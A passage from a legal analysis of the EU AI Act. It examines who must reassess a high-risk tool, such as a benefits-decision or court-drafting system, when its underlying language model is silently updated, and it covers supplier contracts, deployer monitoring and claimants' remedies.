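
The vendor can test the new model only after it has handled real claims. If the tests leave no real doubt, the change was an ordinary update. Otherwise, the agency has been using a substantially modified tool since the night of the switch. Because nobody knows which is true before the tests are run, the vendor should treat a replacement as substantial until it has evidence to the contrary.

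### The case for holding the vendor responsible

Article 43(4) requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new assessment, but it does not specify which company must carry it out. The vendor is the obvious candidate because, as the provider, it must ensure that the tool meets the high-risk requirements and undergoes the right conformity assessment. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the tool's lifecycle, with no exception for problems that start in a bought-in component. The vendor also has the technical file and the test claims, so it could assess the updated tool much faster than anyone else.

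The main objection is that this makes the vendor answer for a change it did not make and may not have known about. One reply is that the vendor chose a model that the supplier can change without the vendor's consent. How convincing that is depends on the vendor's alternatives. A small company may have no power to negotiate, and suppliers eventually retire even the versions they promise not to change.

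Still, the vendor can decide not to build a high-risk tool on a model it can't control, whereas a claimant has no choice. The Act also allows for the vendor's lack of fault without removing its responsibility, because Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

### Could the supplier become the provider?

Alternatively, on a literal reading of Article 25(1)(b), the model supplier is now the provider of the benefits tool. In the text the European Commission reproduces, any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The model supplier is a third party, and its update has substantially modified the tool.

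This reading places the duty on the company that made the change, knew about it and could have announced it. It would give suppliers a strong reason to stop making silent updates.

But the consequences would be strange. A supplier with 300 customers, each selling a high-risk tool, would become the provider of all 300 tools at once. It would have to assess each tool, although it may never have seen any of them and has no test claims for them. Under Article 25(2), the vendor would stop being the provider and would instead have to help the supplier with the assessment. CERRE points out that the Act does not appear to require a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, so the vendor might lose its role without finding out. It would become the provider again when it next made a substantial modification of its own.

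A court could avoid these results by reading Article 25(1)(b) more narrowly. The provision applies to someone who makes a substantial modification "to a high-risk AI system". The supplier updates its own model, which many products use. The update causes a change in the benefits tool, which is enough for Article 3(23), but it is hard to describe the supplier as modifying a tool it may not know exists. Article 25(4) supports the narrow reading because it treats the model supplier as someone who helps the provider to comply. That would make little sense if every major update turned the supplier into the provider.

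A court might reject this fine distinction between causing a change and making one. Even under the distinction, the supplier could become the provider in some cases. For example, the supplier might host a version of the model that it trained specially for the benefits tool, and retrain it on its own initiative to make it stricter about missing documents. Article 25(1)(b) fits much better there, because the supplier knows which high-risk tool it is changing and means to change it. If the vendor had ordered the retraining, the change would be the vendor's own.

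### Can everyone wait until someone notices?

A vendor might argue instead that it has no duty to reassess the tool until it knows about the update, and that until then only its ordinary monitoring duties apply. A company cannot assess a model it does not know about, and the Act gives the argument some support. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action when it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply. Annex VII likewise refers to changes that the provider learns about.

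Under Article 3(23), whether a change is a substantial modification does not depend on anyone knowing about it. If it did, vendors could avoid duties by not checking for model updates, and claimants would be dealing with an unassessed tool for as long as nobody checked.

The argument works better as an account of when the vendor has to act. The tool is substantially modified from the moment of the switch, and the vendor has to respond once it knows about the change or should have known through proper monitoring. This keeps the vendor responsible but starts its duty to respond at a realistic point, and it seems the best reading of the Act as a whole.

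For example, if the supplier switches models on a Wednesday and the vendor runs its fixed test claims every Monday, the vendor might find on Monday that 9% of the recommendations have changed, when repeated runs normally differ by 4%. It should return to the old version if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise it should restrict or disable the tool while it investigates, and tell the agency. The vendor has a good defence for the five days before it found the change, but the claims the tool handled in that time may need another look.

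A vendor that never runs such tests might learn of the switch only six months later, when many people appeal. It should be held responsible for most of that period, because Article 72 requires it to monitor the tool's performance and an automated check for model changes can cost less than a euro a year.

### If the vendor replaces the model and tells no one

If the vendor makes the switch itself, as in CERRE's hiring example, there is no question about who is responsible. The exemption for systems that continue to learn fits this case poorly, because installing a different model replaces what the system has learned. The switch is therefore a substantial modification unless the vendor properly declared it in advance.

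An unforeseen model swap needs a new assessment and a properly declared one does not, whether or not the vendor tells the customer. A silent swap may still break other rules. If the new model has different limits or a different level of accuracy, the instructions the customer relies on are out of date, which is a problem under Article 13. If the vendor leaves the old model's name in the technical documentation, it has also failed to keep that documentation current, and it risks a separate fine if it gives the documentation to an authority as accurate.

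### The written agreement with the supplier

Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and help that the vendor needs. Its original wording covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list, which removes any doubt that the article covers companies that supply only a model. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

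The paragraph does not mention updates or a notice period, but there is a strong argument that the agreement must include one. The vendor must reassess the tool before a substantially different model handles live claims, so advance notice is part of the information it needs to comply.

Notice of a new model falls well within the limits Schnurr proposes on what a vendor can request. The information must be necessary for a specific obligation, and the vendor can ask for more about components that influence the system's risks more. In the benefits tool, no component influences those risks more than the language model.

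Article 25(4) only requires suppliers to give help based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Several large suppliers already sell dated model versions and announce when they will retire them, so it is hard to argue that advance notice goes beyond that standard. Trade secrets are not much of an obstacle either, because a vendor that knows the update's date and can test the new version can prepare without learning how the supplier trained it.

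Schnurr also distinguishes information that the supplier sends unprompted ("push") from information it gives on request ("pull"). Updates belong in the first group, because a vendor can't ask about a change it doesn't know exists. Schnurr acknowledges that sending information unprompted requires suppliers to maintain contact with every customer that provides a high-risk system. However, the paper's list of information that suppliers might share includes updates and patches only "when they become available". The vendor would then know about the update, but too late to test the new model before claimants are exposed to it.

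The duty to have an agreement is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. A minimum notice period for replacing a model would be one of the most useful terms to include.

### Suppliers further up the chain

Many vendors buy access to a model from a cloud company that hosts other developers' models. The vendor has a contract with the cloud company but possibly none with the developer, who decides when to update the model. Schnurr thinks the wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct agreements between the vendor and each supplier, but considers this impractical because a vendor may not know who all its suppliers are.

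Schnurr would instead have information about the update pass along the existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the vendor. This seems the only workable arrangement for large supply chains, but each link adds delay. If the developer gives the cloud company 30 days' notice and the cloud company takes 20 days to pass it on, the vendor has 10 days to test the new model. The arrangement also depends on the contract between the developer and the cloud company, which Schnurr notes Article 25(4) barely addresses.

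A supplier might try to avoid these duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr thinks this should work if the supplier means it, but not if the supplier has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct shows that it knew about the use and accepted it, for instance because it advertised the model for benefit decisions. CERRE finds the law unclear, because Article 25(2) exempts suppliers that forbid high-risk use but Article 25(4) does not. On either view, if the vendor builds the benefits tool on a model whose terms exclude that use, it will probably have no agreement and no right to notice of updates, and it will still have to keep the tool compliant.

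### Cooperation under Article 25(2)

The duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) applies when someone new becomes the provider of an AI system. It doesn't normally help the benefits vendor, because the vendor has been the provider from the start. It matters more when an agency or vendor turns a finished general-purpose assistant into a tool for deciding claims. The company that supplied the assistant is then the initial provider and must help the new provider with documentation, known limitations and access for testing.

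None of these items is advance notice of an update. But the list is not exhaustive, and the new provider's obligations continue after the first conformity assessment. "Necessary information" could reasonably be read to include a warning if the initial provider later replaces the model inside the assistant. *Recital 85*, as reproduced by DATUREX, supports a broad reading because it calls for close cooperation from providers of general-purpose systems that others use as components of high-risk ones. But a recital can't create a notice period by itself.

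### The new fines and their limits

Before the Omnibus, Article 99(4) did not list breaches of the duties in Article 25(2) and (4). MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend these duties to general-purpose model providers and to make breaches punishable. The final text does both. The new point (da) in Article 99(4) adds the duties to the middle tier of fines, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million.

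Article 25(4) is less clear than Article 25(2) about which conduct can lead to a fine. Article 25(2) requires the initial provider to cooperate, so a refusal is an infringement. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the supplier to *specify* the necessary help in a written agreement, so if they have no agreement, both have infringed it. If the supplier promises 60 days' notice in the agreement but then switches models without warning, it has broken its contract. Whether it has also infringed Article 25(4) is debatable, because it did what the paragraph literally requires when it signed.

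Recital 88 supports the stricter view, since it states that suppliers should *provide* the necessary information by written agreement. The purpose of the rule does too, because a promise that the supplier can ignore doesn't enable the vendor to comply. A vendor should still include its own remedies in the contract rather than rely on an authority to enforce it.

### The documentation duty in Article 53

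Providers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 53(1)(b) to draw up documentation for companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that downstream providers need this understanding to integrate a model and to meet their own obligations.

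"Up to date" documentation has to describe the new model once the supplier has released it, but the supplier does not have to publish the description beforehand or alert anyone that it has changed. A vendor that checks the documentation every month could therefore learn of an update four weeks late, even if the supplier complies fully. A duty to keep documentation current is most useful to companies that already depend on the model, so it would be a poor reading to say that the duty concerns only new customers, although the reference to companies that "intend to integrate" the model leaves room to argue this.

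Suppliers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, to show compliance. Signatories commit to updating their documentation for new versions of a model, keeping the earlier documentation for ten years, and answering requests from downstream providers within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The commitment to answer requests helps a vendor confirm a suspected change. The Code does not appear to require any notice period before an update.

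Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) unless their models pose systemic risk. Article 25(4) contains no exemption for such models.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duty took effect, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission has been able to fine suppliers since August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Neither set seems to have focused on what suppliers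 tell vendors about updates, although the Office can demand the relevant documentation.

No provision expressly requires a supplier to announce an update in advance. The best legal basis for such a duty is the agreement that Article 25(4) requires, so a vendor that wants notice should make sure the agreement covers advance notice of updates.

### Fixing the model version by contract

A vendor can prevent most silent updates if its contract gives it a fixed version of the model. The tool then calls that version by a dated name and keeps using it until the vendor adopts a newer release. Switching is then the vendor's own change, which it can test, assess or declare in advance.

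A useful contract would cover more than the name:

- **What stays the same.** The supplier does not alter the model itself, and gives notice before it changes filters, default settings or numerical precision in ways that could affect answers.
- **Retirement.** The notice period is longer than the vendor needs for a new assessment, and the vendor can test the successor throughout. If an assessment takes four months, 30 days' notice is of little use.
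- **Emergencies.** The supplier may fix a serious security flaw immediately, but tells the vendor the same day what it changed.
- **Records.** Each answer comes with the exact version that produced it, and the tool stores this in its logs. Schnurr notes that a company that reaches a component over the internet typically can't see the logs on the supplier's side.
- **Remedies.** If the supplier changes the model without notice, it restores the old version, helps to identify the affected claims and pays for the extra testing.

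A fixed version still needs monitoring, because a model's behaviour can shift under an unchanged name, as Facchini's repeated bias audit suggests. Staying on a fixed version can also preserve a weakness that the supplier has corrected in newer releases. The vendor has to weigh that risk under Article 9 and can't assume the assessed version is safe merely because it is the one on file.

A vendor can also download an openly available model and run it on its own machines, so that no outside supplier can replace it without warning. The vendor must then secure and maintain the model itself, and the risk returns if it pays a hosting company to run the model.

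The Act does not require a fixed model version. But a vendor that builds a high-risk tool on a model the supplier can change at any time without changing its name will struggle to explain how the tool will perform consistently, as Article 15 requires. Tools for courts and benefit agencies should normally use a fixed version, with adequate notice of any change.

### The separate test for modified models

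The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also contain a test for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of one itself. This test is easy to confuse with substantial modification. The indicative threshold for the modification is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.

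Suppose a supplier trained its model with 10²⁵ operations. The benefits vendor would become a model provider if it modified the model using more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) from past claims takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about 1/55,000 of the threshold. Yet this training could easily change which claimants the tool recommends refusing, and so be a substantial modification of the tool.

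A new system prompt can have the same effect as training without using any. The compute threshold therefore can't help a vendor decide whether to reassess its tool. It also doesn't apply to a supplier that updates its own model, because that supplier is already the model's provider.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission intends to review them as technology and the market develop. As of April 2026, the Commission's page on the guidelines listed no revision.

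### When one system's update upsets another

In CERRE's hospital example, the upstream change comes from another high-risk system. The hospital uses a chain of four systems, each from a different vendor. System A scores surgical risk. System B recommends how much anaesthetic to give, and makes more cautious recommendations for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C raises alarms on the ward, and uses a looser threshold for patients with lower scores from A to avoid needless alarms. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on C's estimates.

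The planned recalibration makes A more accurate for elderly people and is probably not a substantial modification of A. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them. Suppose A used to rate an 80-year-old patient as high-risk and now rates the patient just below that level. The new rating may be more accurate, but C was set up for the old scale and will raise an alarm later. D may then classify the patient as ready to leave sooner.

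The argument about the language model does not easily extend to whether C has been substantially modified. The language model produces the benefits tool's own assessment, whereas A's score is one of several pieces of information that C receives about a patient. On that view, A's update changes C's input but not C itself, like the recession that brings unusual claimants to the benefits tool. C's vendor must still address any loss of accuracy through monitoring and corrective action, but it doesn't need a new conformity assessment merely because A changed.

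The answer may be different if C's vendor designed its system around A's score. A then looks much more like a component, and A's vendor supplies an AI system that another provider has integrated into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) would require an agreement between the two vendors, which would obviously include notice of recalibrations. If the hospital connected the systems itself, C's vendor may not know where the scores come from.

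Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, as Mondaq summarises them, several AI systems count as one for classification purposes if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If the hospital's four systems were one system, recalibrating A would clearly change it. That change would not have been foreseen in an initial assessment, because nobody initially assessed the four systems together.

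That would solve the problem of locating the modification but leave unclear who provides the combined system. The hospital is the most likely provider because it chose the parts and connected them, so it could have a provider's duties for a system it never thought of as a single product. The draft rule is also partly meant to stop companies from splitting up a system to escape classification, which is not what happened here. Extending the rule to substantial modification without clearer guidance would be risky.

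For now, the most practical safeguard is for A's vendor to announce each recalibration and for the hospital to pass the notice on to the vendors of B, C and D. The hospital may be the only organisation that knows how all four systems are connected.

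## What courts and agencies must do when a tool changes

A benefits agency sees which of its tool's recommendations case handlers reject and which refusals people appeal. The vendor doesn't have this information, so the agency may be the first to notice that an update has gone wrong. The vendor still has to decide whether to reassess the tool. The agency has lighter duties as a deployer, but it may take on the vendor's duties if it changes the tool itself.

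### Which tools are high-risk

The main deployer duties apply only to high-risk tools, and whether a court tool is high-risk depends partly on who will use it. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission counts courts and other bodies with judicial functions as "judicial authorities" under point 8(a) of Annex III. It excludes the administration that manages the courts, as well as data protection and competition authorities, even though those authorities decide cases. An expert whom a court appoints to analyse evidence can be acting on the court's behalf, so a tool for that work can fall within point 8(a), but a tool for one party's lawyers does not. Point 8(a) also covers arbitration and other out-of-court procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

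Tools that draft decisions in small claims are high-risk. Tools that rank applicants for social housing are also high-risk under point 5(a), whether an authority uses them or a company does on its behalf. The same is true of a tool that divides limited home-care hours among people who already qualify, because it influences how much help each person gets. A tool that deals only with tax remission falls outside point 5(a), because the Commission doesn't regard remission as a benefit in itself.

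Many other tools are not high-risk when a public body buys them, but an update could change that. The Commission's examples suggest where the line runs:

| Tool as bought | Draft classification | Change that could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes court hearings | Outside point 8(a) | It selects or summarises the key arguments |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialisation | Outside point 8(a) | It assesses whether the court has jurisdiction |
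| Builds a timeline from the evidence in a case | Outside point 8(a) | It evaluates the evidence or draws conclusions from it |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Within point 8(a), but exempt | It recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for missing factual points | Within point 8(a), but exempt | It suggests how to resolve those points |
| Identifies people who may need preventive care | Outside point 5(a) | Its output helps to decide who gets care first |

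A court can compare a vendor's release notes with these examples. If its transcription tool gains a button that summarises each side's arguments, the court should ask the vendor how it has classified the new version and keep the button switched off until the vendor answers.

### Instructions, monitoring, logs and registration

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties, several of which can be affected by an update. These duties apply to Annex III tools from 2 December 2027. Older tools have a separate timetable, which runs until August 2030 for public authorities.

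The agency has to use the tool according to its instructions, and the people who oversee the tool must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If a new version is less reliable with handwritten documents and its instructions require case handlers to check those documents themselves, the agency has to change its working routine and probably retrain its staff. It can only do this in time if the instructions arrive before the update, and it can hardly be at fault for not following instructions it hadn't yet received.

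An agency must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It doesn't first have to show that an update caused the problem. People still need their benefits while the tool is suspended, so the agency needs enough staff who can decide claims without it.

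Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. An appeal against a refused benefit can easily last longer than that, so the agency should normally keep the relevant logs until the appeal ends, subject to data protection law. If the vendor stores the logs, the agency needs a contractual right to them.

A public authority that finds a high-risk tool missing from the EU database may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. This rule refers to tools the authority "envisages" using, which suggests a check before first use. If a substantially modified tool counts as a new system, as Recital 128 suggests, the authority should check again before using the new version. Article 49 and Annex VIII also require the authority to register its own use of the tool and keep that entry up to date.

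Agencies must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk tool, but the Act does not require a fresh notice for each version.

### Does the agency have to detect a silent update?

No provision expressly requires an agency to find out whether the model inside its tool has changed. The closest is the duty to monitor, and its scope depends on the tool's instructions for use. If the instructions require the agency to run 100 fixed claims through the tool every month and report any differences, the agency must do so. If they only require it to "report unusual behaviour", it has to take notice of such behaviour but probably doesn't need its own testing programme.

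Requiring each of 200 agencies to test the same tool for model changes would repeat work that the provider can do once. The provider chose the model, holds the technical file and must run the post-market monitoring system. One could still argue for a stronger duty on agencies, because monitoring is of little use if it misses a complete change of model, and because a public body owes claimants more care than an ordinary customer owes a vendor.

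The Digital Omnibus gives some further support to the narrower reading. The new Article 4a(2) allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union added that the paragraph does not oblige them to do so. This statement doesn't cancel duties that arise elsewhere, but it suggests that legislators wanted to permit bias testing by deployers, not require it.

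An agency probably has no general duty to detect unannounced updates, but it can't ignore signs of one. Case handlers might report that the tool's reasons are written in a new style, or the share of recommended refusals might jump. The agency should then ask the vendor whether anything has changed. If the signs point to a risk to claimants' rights, the agency must suspend the tool even if the vendor insists that nothing has changed.

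Simple counts can reveal a large change in a tool. Suppose the tool normally recommends refusing 20% of the 2,000 claims it handles each week. If nothing has changed, the weekly figure should fall within about two percentage points of 20% in 95% of weeks. A rise to 24% is therefore a reason to call the vendor, although a change in who is applying could also explain it. The method is much weaker for small groups. If 200 of the weekly claimants are self-employed, chance alone can move their refusal rate by more than five points, so the same rise among them could go unnoticed for weeks.

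### Updating the fundamental rights impact assessment

Many deployers must also assess how a high-risk tool could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, the duty covers bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. It applies to every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. It would make little sense to exempt ministries and courts from this duty, although EU procurement law uses "bodies governed by public law" for organisations separate from the state.

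The deployer describes how and how often it will use the tool, whom the tool is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if that harm occurs. The deployer must take the necessary steps to update any of this information that it "considers" out of date, according to the second paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 27* page.

This test differs from the test for a substantial modification. If the vendor retrains the benefits tool under a properly declared plan and accuracy for self-employed claimants falls from 88% to 87%, the tool needs no new conformity assessment, but the agency may still have to revise its description of the harm to those claimants. If the agency cuts the number of reviewers per claim from two to one, it has to update the section on human oversight even if the software stays the same. A security patch that changes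 no recommendations normally requires no revision.

When a tool that an agency already uses is substantially modified, the more natural rule is Article 27(2), which specifically covers changes during use and requires only an update to the impact assessment. Recital 128 supports requiring an entirely new assessment, because the duty applies to the first use of a system and the modified tool counts as a new one. After a model replacement, the agency would have to reconsider most of the risks under either rule. The main practical difference is that the agency clearly must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of a new assessment, whereas Article 27 does not mention notification of updates.

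The word "considers" makes the duty depend on the agency's view, so this article doesn't require the agency to search for silent updates either. Data protection law is stricter in this respect. Article 35(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a review of the data protection impact assessment, where necessary, at least when the risk of the processing changes, whether or not the agency has formed an opinion about that risk.

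The Omnibus reduces the paperwork by letting the agency include or refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The AI Office must develop a questionnaire template. It would be useful if the template included a question about which version of the tool the assessment covers.

### When the public body becomes the provider

A public body that develops a tool and puts it into service under its own name is the tool's provider, so it is responsible for every later update, including a new model from its supplier. For example, a court that builds its own drafting assistant can't treat the company that supplies the language model as the assistant's provider.

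An agency can also become the provider of a tool it bought. Under Article 25(1)(a), this happens if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though the European Commission notes that a contract can allocate the provider's obligations differently. An agency that wants its own logo on the benefits tool should therefore make sure the contract leaves those obligations with the vendor. Otherwise, the agency may have to decide whether each of the vendor's updates is a substantial modification.

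Under Article 25(1)(b), an agency that retrains the scoring component on its own past decisions becomes the provider if the retraining is a substantial modification and the tool remains high-risk. If the vendor foresaw the retraining in its initial assessment and set limits on the data and tests for the result, an agency that stays within those limits remains a deployer. If the vendor included a "retrain" button but did not assess its use, an agency that presses it takes a considerable risk of becoming the provider.

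### Choosing a model from the vendor's menu

Some vendors let customers choose the language model. Suppose the benefits tool's settings page offers models A, B and C, and an agency switches from A to B because B is cheaper. On a literal reading, the agency has changed the system and may therefore have made a substantial modification.

If the vendor assessed the tool with all three models, an agency that switches to model B has not substantially modified it. The vendor foresaw the choice and showed that each version complies, so the agency is using the product as the vendor intended, just as it would be if it changed the display language. The agency should still update its impact assessment if B has different weaknesses.

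The case is harder when a vendor's menu offers models A and B, the vendor assessed only A, and an agency switches to B. The agency might count as the provider, because it made the switch and a deployer can become a provider under Article 25(1)(b). But the vendor built the menu and invited customers to choose B. The tool with B was therefore already one of the versions the vendor put on the market, and the vendor should have assessed it. Otherwise, a customer that follows the instructions would become responsible for a gap in the vendor's documentation that the customer can't see.

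The second argument is stronger, at least if the instructions present B as suitable for benefit decisions. It is weaker if the vendor labels B "experimental, not for live claims". An agency that uses B on live claims anyway breaks the instructions and has probably made an unforeseen modification itself. The same is true if it connects a model that isn't on the menu, for example through a field that accepts any model's address.

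The position would be less certain if an agency knew B hadn't been assessed and chose it anyway. Article 25 doesn't mention knowledge, but a court would have less reason to protect such an agency. A written statement from the vendor that its conformity assessment covers each option would settle most of these questions before anyone changes the setting.

### Accepting an upgrade

An agency that installs a vendor's update has not made the modification in any ordinary sense. The vendor wrote the update, decided what it would change and offered it to every customer. If installing it were enough to make an agency a provider, 200 agencies that installed the same update would each have a duty to assess an identical tool. Under Article 25(2), the vendor would also stop being the provider of each agency's tool, although only the vendor knows what the update contains.

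The agency remains a deployer even if the update later turns out to be a substantial modification that the vendor failed to assess. It still has to read the new instructions and check the registration, and it has to suspend the tool if it has reason to suspect a risk.

Responsibility for an upgrade is less clear when the agency orders it. If the agency asks for a stricter threshold and the vendor builds, tests and releases the change under its own name, the vendor should remain the provider. If the agency specifies the change in detail and has its own contractor install it against the vendor's advice, the agency has made the modification.

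An agency doesn't become a provider by refusing an upgrade. Keeping the assessed version can be sensible while the vendor's evidence is incomplete, but the agency can't do so indefinitely if that version has a known security flaw or the vendor is about to retire the model.

### Tools already in courts and agencies

European public bodies already use tools built by technology companies or running on their models. IBM helped develop two German examples. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart introduced OLGA to sort large numbers of appeals about diesel emissions. The local court in Frankfurt tested Frauke on compensation claims against airlines. Frauke extracted details such as the flight and the delay, and helped judges assemble judgments from standard passages. In January 2024 Austria's public employment service launched the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model.

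Under the Commission's draft, a tool like Frauke would probably be high-risk because it closely resembles the draft's example of a system for repetitive cases. A tool like OLGA could be exempt if it only sorts cases by type. The Berufsinfomat gave general information about careers and didn't evaluate anyone's eligibility for a benefit. But the draft includes employment and training services in point 5(a), so a version that decided who qualified for a training place would be high-risk.

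Public accounts of these tools describe their tasks in much more detail than their versions. A litigant whose claim went through such a tool would struggle to find out which model was running on a particular day. The EU database may not help much, because Annex VIII doesn't expressly require providers to give the version of the underlying model or a list of past updates. They must give the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify and trace it, along with its purpose and basic logic. For most systems the entry also includes the instructions for use, which should at least describe the pre-determined changes.

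### The EU's model contract clauses

An agency can get better information through its contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template for public buyers, but it is a working document and not the Commission's official position. According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the clauses are non-binding, and a second template covers tools that are not high-risk.

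The clauses define the AI system to include new versions, so the vendor's promises also cover updates. Their definition of substantial modification is close to the one in Article 3(23), except that compliance means meeting the requirements in the contract, and the intended purpose is mainly the use that the public body intends. Suppose the contract requires 91% accuracy and an unforeseen update reduces it to 90%. The vendor might argue that 90% is still appropriate under Article 15, but the update is a substantial modification under the clauses because it affected compliance with the contract.

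The vendor then has to carry out the contract's assessment procedure and update the technical documentation and instructions. That documentation includes the tool's version, its relation to earlier versions, any third-party models and their licensing arrangements. An optional clause lets the agency publish this information in a register. The agency may also audit the vendor once a year or in relation to any substantial modification. The agency pays for the auditor and owes the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach.

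The clauses leave gaps for silent updates. They require a new assessment when the system is "Substantially Modified by the Supplier", where "Supplier" means the vendor. This wording doesn't clearly cover a model supplier that replaces the model without the vendor's involvement. The agency still has some protection, because the vendor promises that the tool will meet the contract's requirements until the contract ends, whoever causes a failure. But that promise helps only after the tool has fallen short, whereas an assessment could reveal the problem earlier.

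The clauses also don't require the vendor to announce an update in advance or get the agency's consent. The agency receives new documentation "subsequently", possibly after its case handlers have started using the new version. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells warns that much more needs to be done for public bodies to avoid botched AI purchases.

A public buyer could close both gaps by adding a few sentences to the contract. These could extend the duty to reassess to cover changes by subcontractors and model suppliers, and require enough notice for the agency to test the new version and train its staff. They could also let the agency postpone any update that isn't urgently needed for security. A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but several agencies that buy the same tool could ask for them together.

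### Decisions made with an altered tool

If the supplier replaces the model without notice and the tool helps to decide 2,000 claims before anyone notices, the AI Act does not make those decisions invalid. The Act regulates the tool and the companies and authorities responsible for it. National law largely determines how the change affects the legal status of each decision.

The AI Act gives a claimant two ways to respond. The first is a right to an explanation. Under the text on RGPD's *Article 86* page, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from an Annex III high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms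 their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The article doesn't mention versions. But an agency can't accurately explain the tool's role by describing a model it had stopped using, so it needs to know which version handled the claim. It is less clear whether the agency must volunteer that nobody had assessed the new version. A claimant should ask directly, although the agency might reply that the conformity assessment isn't a "main element" of the decision.

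Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it. In an opinion piece, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR has an equivalent right. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most where a case handler makes a real decision with the tool's help. The boundary between the two rights is uncertain. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. An agency whose staff almost always follow the tool's recommendation could be in a similar position.

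A claimant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, a remedy in Section 4 of the Act's Chapter IX. The authority can investigate the update and order the vendor to correct or withdraw the tool, but it doesn't decide whether the claimant should receive the benefit. A claimant who wants the benefit still has to appeal by the deadline.

Whether the refusal stands depends on national administrative law, which differs between countries. Under section 42 of Book X of Germany's Social Code, a person generally can't have a decision annulled solely for a procedural error that obviously didn't influence the outcome. Since its *Danthony* judgment of 2011, France's Conseil d'État has asked whether a procedural defect may have influenced the decision or deprived the person of a safeguard. A French claimant could argue that the conformity assessment is such a safeguard, and that they therefore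 don't have to show that the new model changed the result.

An agency could argue that the missing assessment isn't a defect in its own procedure, because the vendor was responsible for it. That is reasonable if the agency's staff examined the claim properly and could justify the refusal without the tool, but much less convincing if they copied the tool's reasons into the decision.

The type of benefit also matters. If the law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to unemployment benefit, a court can usually check those conditions itself and correct a wrong refusal, whatever the tool recommended. If the agency has discretion, for instance over hardship payments, the court may be unable to substitute its own choice, so it is more important to know how far an unassessed model shaped the agency's decision.

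EU law does not allow these national rules to make the rights it grants practically impossible or excessively difficult to enforce. A claimant can rarely prove that a model change caused a refusal, because the agency or vendor holds the logs. A national court could therefore require the agency to show that the change made no difference. The Austrian social affairs ministry's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025) describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

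An agency should review the 2,000 claims without waiting for appeals. If the assessed version is still available, the agency can run the claims through it and have case handlers review those whose recommendation changes. If 9% change, they will have 180 claims to review, and they should start with refusals because those claimants may be without money. A sample of the other claims is also worth reviewing, in case both versions made the same mistake.

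Some people will have received money because the altered tool wrongly recommended approval. National law often protects people who relied in good faith on a favourable decision, so the agency can't assume it may reclaim the payments. Claimants were even less likely than the agency to know that the model had changed.

In court cases, the usual remedy is to appeal the judgment. Article 74(8) of the Act prevents market surveillance from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so an authority can act against an unassessed drafting tool but cannot reopen a case in which a judge used it. If the appeal deadline passes before anyone discovers the update, the judgment will normally stand unless national law allows the case to be reopened.

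## Tools already in use before the rules apply

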